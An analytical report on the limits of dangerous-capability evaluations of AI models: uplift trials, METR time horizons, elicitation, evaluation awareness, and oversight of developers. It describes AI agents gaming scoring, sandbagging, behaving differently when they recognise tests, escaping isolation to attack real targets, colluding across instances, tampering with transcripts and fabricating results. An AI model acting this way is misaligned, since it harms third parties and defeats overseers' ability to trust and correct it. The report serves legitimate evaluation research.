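*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

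The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was therefore 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

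The trial could show so little because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect that a government would care about.

Other measurements from the same trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models succeeded more often at the cell-growing task (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks in a statistical analysis, the researchers estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence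 than a planned test. In the chat logs, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the DNA sequences wrong, which explains part of the pattern. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The benefit is much clearer when novices work only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a set of biology benchmarks. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is larger than the ratio of the success rates, about 3.4, so describing the result as "four times as likely" overstates it. The benefit also varied by task. The average score on one coding task rose from 0.17 to 0.78, while the groups with and without models did about equally well on long written answers about virology.

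Two earlier results, from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), concern written plans.

| Trial | What participants did | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63% against 25%, with wide margins of error | The model improves a plan on paper |
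| AISI (2025) | Wrote a laboratory plan for recovering a virus | Almost five times as likely to be workable | Models help non-experts to plan laboratory work |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Answered questions and wrote code | Accuracy of over 17% against about 5% | Models clearly help novices at a desk |
| Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory for eight weeks | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the central tasks | Models of mid-2025 gave novices no very large advantage on typical laboratory tasks |

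The benefit seems to shrink when people have to work with their hands. That fits the chat logs and the popularity of YouTube, since watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. But the trials used different models, tasks and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the trial's last week and is now more than a year old.

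Repeating the trial with every new model would be slow and expensive, and it is getting harder to find people who are used to working without AI. A cheaper design compares two models. In METR's pilot on AI research, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can show a developer how much more a new model helps people than its predecessor does, but not how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

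### From a test task to an attack

The laboratory trial left out some of the hardest parts of a biological attack. The organisers supplied the premises, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than real cloning work.

In other respects the trial was harder than a real attempt. Participants worked alone, could not message anyone for help, could not study between sessions and had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker could recruit a trained biologist and carry on for a year. It is therefore unclear whether real attempts would succeed more or less often than those in the trial.

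Cybersecurity tests often leave out the defender. A 1% success rate is dangerous if an attacker can try 300 times in private, as someone looking for flaws in a browser can do on their own computer. The same rate is much less dangerous against a company's live network, where ten failed attempts may alert the staff.

The number of attackers matters as well, and no test measures it. A simple estimate of the extra attacks a model causes is

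extra attacks = N × Δp × s

where N is the number of serious attempts, Δp is how much the model raises the chance of completing the stage under test, and s is the chance of completing all the other stages. Suppose that a model raises a novice's chance of completing one stage of a biological attack from 5% to 17%, so that Δp = 0.12. One analyst expects five attempts in a decade and gives each a 1% chance of getting through the other stages. That makes 5 × 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.006 extra attacks per decade, or about one in 1,700 years. Another analyst expects 100 attempts and puts the chance at 10%, which makes 100 × 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2 extra attacks per decade.

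Both analysts accept the same test result, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 200. A larger trial would reduce the uncertainty about the 0.12 but would not resolve the rest of their disagreement. The 0.12 also applies only to novices. A trained virologist might complete this stage without help but need the model for a stage that the trial did not include.

### When the scores reach the top

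Besides comparing a new model with a safe predecessor or simulating an attack, a developer can try to show that the model cannot supply some skill that experts believe attackers lack. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment.

The bottleneck argument works only while models fail the test. If experts believe that novices cannot make a weapon because they cannot correct mistakes in the laboratory, a developer can argue that this obstacle remains as long as its model does badly on a test of correcting such mistakes. Once the model scores near the top, the test is saturated and the developer can no longer make that argument. But the high score doesn't show that the model has crossed the developer's threshold either, because a written test is easier than laboratory work.

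ExploitBench saturated within a few months. In June 2026 OpenAI could still use it to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with Mythos Preview, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. A perfect score is a strong reason for concern, but OpenAI could not determine from it how far Astra's ability exceeded the test, or whether the next model would be stronger. OpenAI then turned to harder tests, each of which took more skilled work than the one before and covered fewer targets.

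For some abilities, no harder test is ready, so Anthropic had to rely on subjective assessments of whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Such assessments have some value because researchers who have worked with a model for weeks may notice that it abandons difficult projects or chooses poor experiments, which no benchmark would record. But outsiders cannot repeat these assessments as they could a test, and the people making them work for the company that wants to release the model.

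A top score can also make a model look more useful than it is. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

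METR's time horizon is an attempt to build a scale with no maximum score. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it, so evaluators can extend the scale by adding longer tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's working time rather than the model's, since a model is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes.

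To calculate the horizon, METR has people attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be marked by a computer. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would often be faster.

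GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.

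The error bars are very wide. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, the human times for these were more often guesses, and the model came close to solving every task. METR (2026) had expanded the task set in January, but the latest models still failed relatively few tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The scale had also saturated until the November update extended it.

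A few tasks can change the estimate a lot. The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The critique objects to people drawing conclusions about national competition and the arrival of human-level AI from only 14 tasks.

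The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 or 92 hours. Policymakers can therefore trust the speed of improvement more than any single value, and a law that applied to models above a 40-hour horizon would be hard to enforce fairly.

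Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

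The largest disagreement is about how well time horizons apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of models. At a success rate of 80%, horizons derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted scores from another index into time horizons, and a company's real work may include tasks that nobody could complete as written. Still, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and has found that models do worse on messy tasks.

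The November update also included some work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. How reassuring this is depends on the danger. A model that cannot choose a good research question is some way from automating AI research, but a computer can check whether an exploit works, so hacking is more like the tasks on which models improve fastest.

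### Does the 2024 argument hold up?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot show the upper limit of a model's abilities, and cannot reliably forecast what future models will do or assess the danger from a model acting on its own. They do not think more thorough testing would solve this, because current methods infer a model's abilities from its observed behaviour. They still value tests for showing the minimum a model can do and for providing shared evidence for decisions, but they reject them as the main way of making AI safe.

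Events, including Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 and OpenAI's about Astra, have mostly supported the claim about upper bounds, but it is too strong for models well below a threshold. If a model fails at much easier versions of a task, despite serious efforts to help it, that is good evidence that it cannot do the hard version. The laboratory trial also produced a kind of upper limit, since its pooled estimate makes an average benefit of more than 2.6 times unlikely. This limit applies to how much certain people gained from certain models, and it is weak evidence of what more skilled users could achieve with them. It can still be useful for assessing misuse, where Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need only consider what people can get out of a model.

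A test score is good evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding them. Testers can have an advantage if only they can use the model without safeguards or train it further. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A foreign intelligence service might also have more expertise than the testers. The same test result is therefore better evidence about the risk from amateurs using a closed model than about the risk from a state using an open one.

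Barnett and Thiergart were more confident about lower bounds than later evidence justifies, writing that a success "conclusively establishes" that a model has the ability. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) concluded that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts. A model that gets the answer by cheating has not shown the ability the task was supposed to measure, though it has shown a different and perhaps worrying one.

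The record on forecasting is mixed. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By November it was about a working week, so the forecast was right about the direction but probably too low by a factor of nearly two. Predicting when a particular dangerous ability will appear, as Barnett and Thiergart asked for, is harder. Safety frameworks often rely on weaker warning signs coming first and leaving enough time to prepare. The two Firefox exploits by Opus 4.6 were such a sign, but Anthropic announced the far more capable Mythos Preview only about two months after releasing Opus 4.6.

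The claim about models acting on their own has held up best. Barnett and Thiergart warned that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, and that testing after training could come too late because the model might already have caused harm during training or internal use. In July 2026, agents attacked real targets during tests at OpenAI and AISI, before the evaluators had a result to act on.

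## Can a model behave differently in a test than in use?

Evaluators usually have a few weeks with a model, while its users have it for months, with newer tools, and give it tasks that nobody tried in testing. The test result can therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. The testers may not have got the model to perform at its best, or somebody may add tools or training afterwards. The model may also do badly on purpose, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

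### Weak elicitation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its elicitation must improve a lot before it could claim to match what a determined attacker might achieve. Weak elicitation makes a test understate risk. Evaluators can look for it by putting in more work and checking whether the score still rises. If another week spent on prompts adds ten points, the first score was not close to the limit. If the extra week adds nothing, they have got what they can from that method, though a different method might still raise the score.

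The gains can be very large, as they were for the small Qwen model that caught up with o3-mini. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with Naptime's scaffolding. A developer with an indicative threshold of 50% would have placed the same model well below the threshold on the first score and well above it on the second.

A developer can allow for this by acting early. If the threshold is a score of T, and better elicitation might multiply a score by g, the developer should act once the measured score s reaches

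s = T / g

If a developer's threshold is 50% and the model's score could later double, the developer should act at 25%. If it releases the model at 30% without extra safeguards and new scaffolding then doubles the score, it will have to add the safeguards while the public is already using the model. But allowing for a gain as large as Naptime's (a factor of about 14) would mean acting at 3.6%, and a rule that strict would catch many harmless models. The size of the gain is unknown until somebody finds the better method, so developers have to guess it from their experience with earlier models.

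Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, the prompts may work only on those tasks. AISI therefore uses one set of tasks to refine prompts and a separate set for the final score.

### Tools and training added after the test

Further training can change what a model is willing to do as well as what it can do. In September 2026 Anthropic described a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face. It made each step easy so that the test measured willingness more than skill. None of its eight production models attacked. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. That variant attacked in 38% of runs. Few customers would train a model that way on purpose, but a customer whose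 training tasks have flaws could do it by accident. The finding that Opus 4.8 didn't attack therefore doesn't cover every model that people build from it.

Later training can also make an old result too pessimistic. Anthropic used 12 simulated scenarios to measure biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and about 1.7 late in training. A developer that tests an unfinished version to save time may therefore overestimate a problem that later training reduces, or miss one that it introduces.

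Before release, evaluators can test a model with the best available scaffolding and some further training. They can account for tools invented later only by watching for changes and testing again.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model "sandbags" when it deliberately fails a task it can do. The test then understates the model's ability, and giving the model better tools may not help, since it could fail with those too. As of December 2025, AISI had seen models sandbag only when instructed to. Astra has since shown that it can follow such an instruction without being detected.

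Evaluators look for sandbagging mainly in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the group checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about whether anything might make the results misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, and the review also revealed many cases of cheating.

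The first check works only if the model writes down what it is doing, and the second only if the developer knows the answers and gives them honestly. METR expected that applying the approach to more capable models would take considerable further work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

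Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that those capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that fails only in tests must be able to recognise them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to its July incident, separates two kinds of recognition that bias a test in opposite directions. A model may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, so the test overstates the risk. If it thinks somebody is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the risk.

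The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

To measure awareness, the team read each model's full reasoning and afterwards asked it an open question about the purpose of the exercise. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified that purpose in 45% of its answers. The first figure may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the second may be too high, because the question may prompt a model to work out something it had not considered during the task.

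Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had improved or had only become better at spotting this kind of test. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate r when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

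observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If a model suppresses a behaviour whenever it recognises a test, an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of 2% if it recognises half the tests, and 10% if it recognises nine in ten. Nobody can measure precisely how often a model recognises tests, so a low observed rate from a model that often does is weak evidence that the true rate is low.

The other bias affects Astra most. In 89% of its runs, Astra's reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Sol's reasoning did so in 24% of runs, and the other models' in less than 10%. Astra might have attacked less often if its reasoning had treated the challenge as real. AISI left Astra out of a second experiment, which replicated the July incident, because it could not trust the model's results.

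GPT-5.5's clean record has a different weakness, which is that the model may go ahead when an attack looks easy. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's cited harm or the limits of the task.

Anthropic ran a similar exercise with its own simulator and a task that had no permitted solution.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took at least one severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
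|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 is the worst of these models in both sets of figures, but the rates for the newest models differ widely between the two. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity. Anthropic also says that its automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. A regulator who saw only one set of figures could conclude that the problem had almost disappeared or that it still affected a third of runs, depending on which set it was.

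### What happens when the model has evidence that the target is real?

In every run of Anthropic's exercise where the model took a severely harmful action, it treated something about the situation as fake. That would be reassuring if models could reliably tell a simulation from reality, so both teams made it clearer whether the situation was real and tested how the models behaved.

AISI reran its July incident in simulation from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software maintainer, a real person with no part in the exercise. It edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the notes also included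 a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Extra evidence changed a model's answers much sooner than its actions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the researchers worded the question. An evaluator who only questioned these models would have underestimated the danger.

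Anthropic found much the same when it replayed a separate incident involving Mythos 5. The model stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, was much less likely to continue when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

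Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because the real incidents began with outputs that described real people and systems as part of an exercise.

### The break-ins of 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, examines the attack on Hugging Face and mostly covers the week from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test scored them, so that they could pass without solving the task. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its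 agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the software flaw they were supposed to use could not produce a working attack. An honest agent fails an impossible task and so looks less capable than it is, while one that cheats may pass and look better at hacking than it is.

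Testers normally check for cheating by reading the transcripts, but METR found that agents had tampered with about 7% of those it examined, making them unreliable in places. The false entries were small and rarely seemed meant to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring software. Even so, evaluators can no longer assume that a transcript accurately records what an agent did.

The agents also achieved things together that none could have managed alone. Testing one agent on one task provides little evidence of what hundreds could do as a group, and customers can deliberately connect agents. A test of the public product would also have missed the main model involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same findings, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal model.

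Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and the company later found a fourth. All four involved Claude acting as a single agent. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had left a connection open by mistake. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

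In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept describing the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the model said about its own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to the model's biased reasoning and recklessness. Its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

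AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). AISI's overall figure of 10 in 122 runs (8%) obscures how much worse Mythos 5 was than the other models, which must account for only one such run in 79.

### Testing as a source of risk

Testers had created many of the conditions that made these incidents possible. They had told the models to hack something, turned off the safeguards to measure full ability, and let Anthropic's agents work for 10 to 34 hours. Some tasks had no solution. UK AISI describes an earlier case in which a misconfigured, unsolvable test led a model to run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt caused no damage.

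Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This view is plausible for most customers, but Project Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 for security work with fewer safeguards, which is closer to the test conditions. When Anthropic also simulated ordinary jobs such as data engineering, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its permitted environment in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

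Since July, evaluators have tried to make their tests safe even when the model misbehaves. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic now sets requirements that outside firms must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's changes under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

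A sealed environment is safer, but a model may find it easier to recognise as artificial, which makes the results weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use. A more realistic test can harm real people if the isolation fails. AISI is working on better simulations, which would ease this trade-off, but Astra's 89% suggests that the best models may be getting better at detecting simulations faster than evaluators can improve them.

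### Retesting after release

AISI tests models after release as well as before, partly to see how they perform in practice and partly to have a baseline for judging newer ones. It lists product changes and discoveries by outsiders that could justify testing a model again. After July, Anthropic and AISI both built new tests from the incidents and ran them on several models, and the last row of the table reflects this work.

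| What happens | Why the earlier result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| The developer adds web search, links to other software or a longer context window (the amount of text the model can work with at once) | The testers never saw the model with these tools |
| The developer lets customers train the model further | Customers may add abilities or remove restraints |
| Outsiders release a better agent framework or prompting method | Anyone can now get more out of the same model |
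| Somebody discovers a new way around the safeguards | The earlier safeguard test did not include it |
| The model does something harmful that the tests did not predict | The tests probably missed a whole type of situation |

Evaluators cannot repeat every test each time a system changes. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power were already putting pressure on them. A sensible retest would start with whatever has changed. If a new agent framework mainly helps with coding, the cyber tests need repeating before the biology ones.

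Reviewing old tests can also reveal incidents that were missed at the time. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, a break-in from January 2026 that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. It found no other case as serious.

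## Who checks the developer's own results?

A developer usually designs, runs and interprets the tests of its own model, and earns money once the model goes on sale. This can bias its conclusions even if nobody lies. Staff make many judgements that could reasonably go either way, such as whether another week of elicitation is worth the delay. If they settle most of these in favour of release, their conclusion can be wrong even if every number in the report is accurate.

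In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report that METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

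The wording mattered because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is one of the triggers for Anthropic's automated research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Three ways to check a result

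An outsider can repeat the developer's test to catch scoring mistakes and lucky runs, but any flaw in the test itself will affect the second result too. If Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench because the answers were in its training data, another group running ExploitBench would also have found 100%.

A different test can expose such a flaw. When AISI ran its own simulations of Astra in September, the model behaved worse than in OpenAI's tests. A discrepancy like this can mean that one of the tests is faulty or that the two measure different things, so this kind of check can take longer to interpret.

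The third kind of check is a review of the developer's evidence and reasoning, which may not involve new tests. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it.

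METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field. Repeating a benchmark would not have revealed the problem, which was how Anthropic inferred a claim about risk from a staff survey. But METR published its review in May, about three months after the model's release.

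### What makes an outside check worth having?

Outside investigators can revise their findings when they have more time. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate the attack on Hugging Face, at first for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and METR reports that they substantially expanded and revised their account both times. Until the third visit they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They then received a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for agents that used the message board.

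An evaluator who depends on the developer for data also needs a way to tell whether the developer has left out the most damaging data. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had also supplied the messages, so this was not a complete safeguard, but a company hiding something would have had to alter two large sets of records consistently.

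The evaluator also needs the right version of the model, since further training can make the results out of date. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not run the internal model that carried out most of the attack, so it could read what the agents had done but could not test how they would act in other circumstances. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and could have lied without anyone noticing.

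The developer also decides which questions the evaluator may answer. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Regulators would probably care about the omitted questions at least as much as about how the agents collaborated.

Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group accepts no compensation for its evaluations. Donations fund its work, though developers let it use their models for free. METR estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 of credit during their six days at OpenAI.

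An unpaid evaluator, like a government institute, still depends on the company for future access. For METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR was unusually open about its dependence on the companies. It disclosed that it had set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

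Confidentiality rules make companies more willing to share secrets, but they also limit who can find mistakes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, so other METR staff with relevant expertise may be unable to help find mistakes.

It also matters whether the developer can stop publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the pilot with four developers, no company could veto the public report, but each could redact its own secrets or withdraw without the public being told.

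Even a rarely used veto makes the published record harder to interpret. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews and four reveal serious problems, but companies block publication of two of those four. Readers will see problems in two of eight reviews, or 25%, when the true share is 40%. If evaluators announced every review at the start, readers would at least know that two were missing.

METR doesn't need permission to test models that are already public, and it has evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. It can publish what it likes about them, but it learns nothing about how the companies use or monitor their models internally.

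### Two METR evaluations compared

In June 2026, METR ran a fairly conventional test of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, around the time of its release. In later work at Anthropic, METR examined the company's research as a whole.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How capable is the model at software and research tasks? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's progress? |
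| Time | METR had access before release and published on 26 June, when the limited preview began | Eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October |
| Models | The final version and a "railfree" one | Performance data on released and unreleased models, without unrestricted access to the unreleased ones |
| Reasoning and internal data | Raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire and some internal incidents | Data on computing power, staffing and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
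| Payment | None | None, but free use of models |
| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the post | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

METR could not produce a reliable score for Sol because the model cheated so often. It estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

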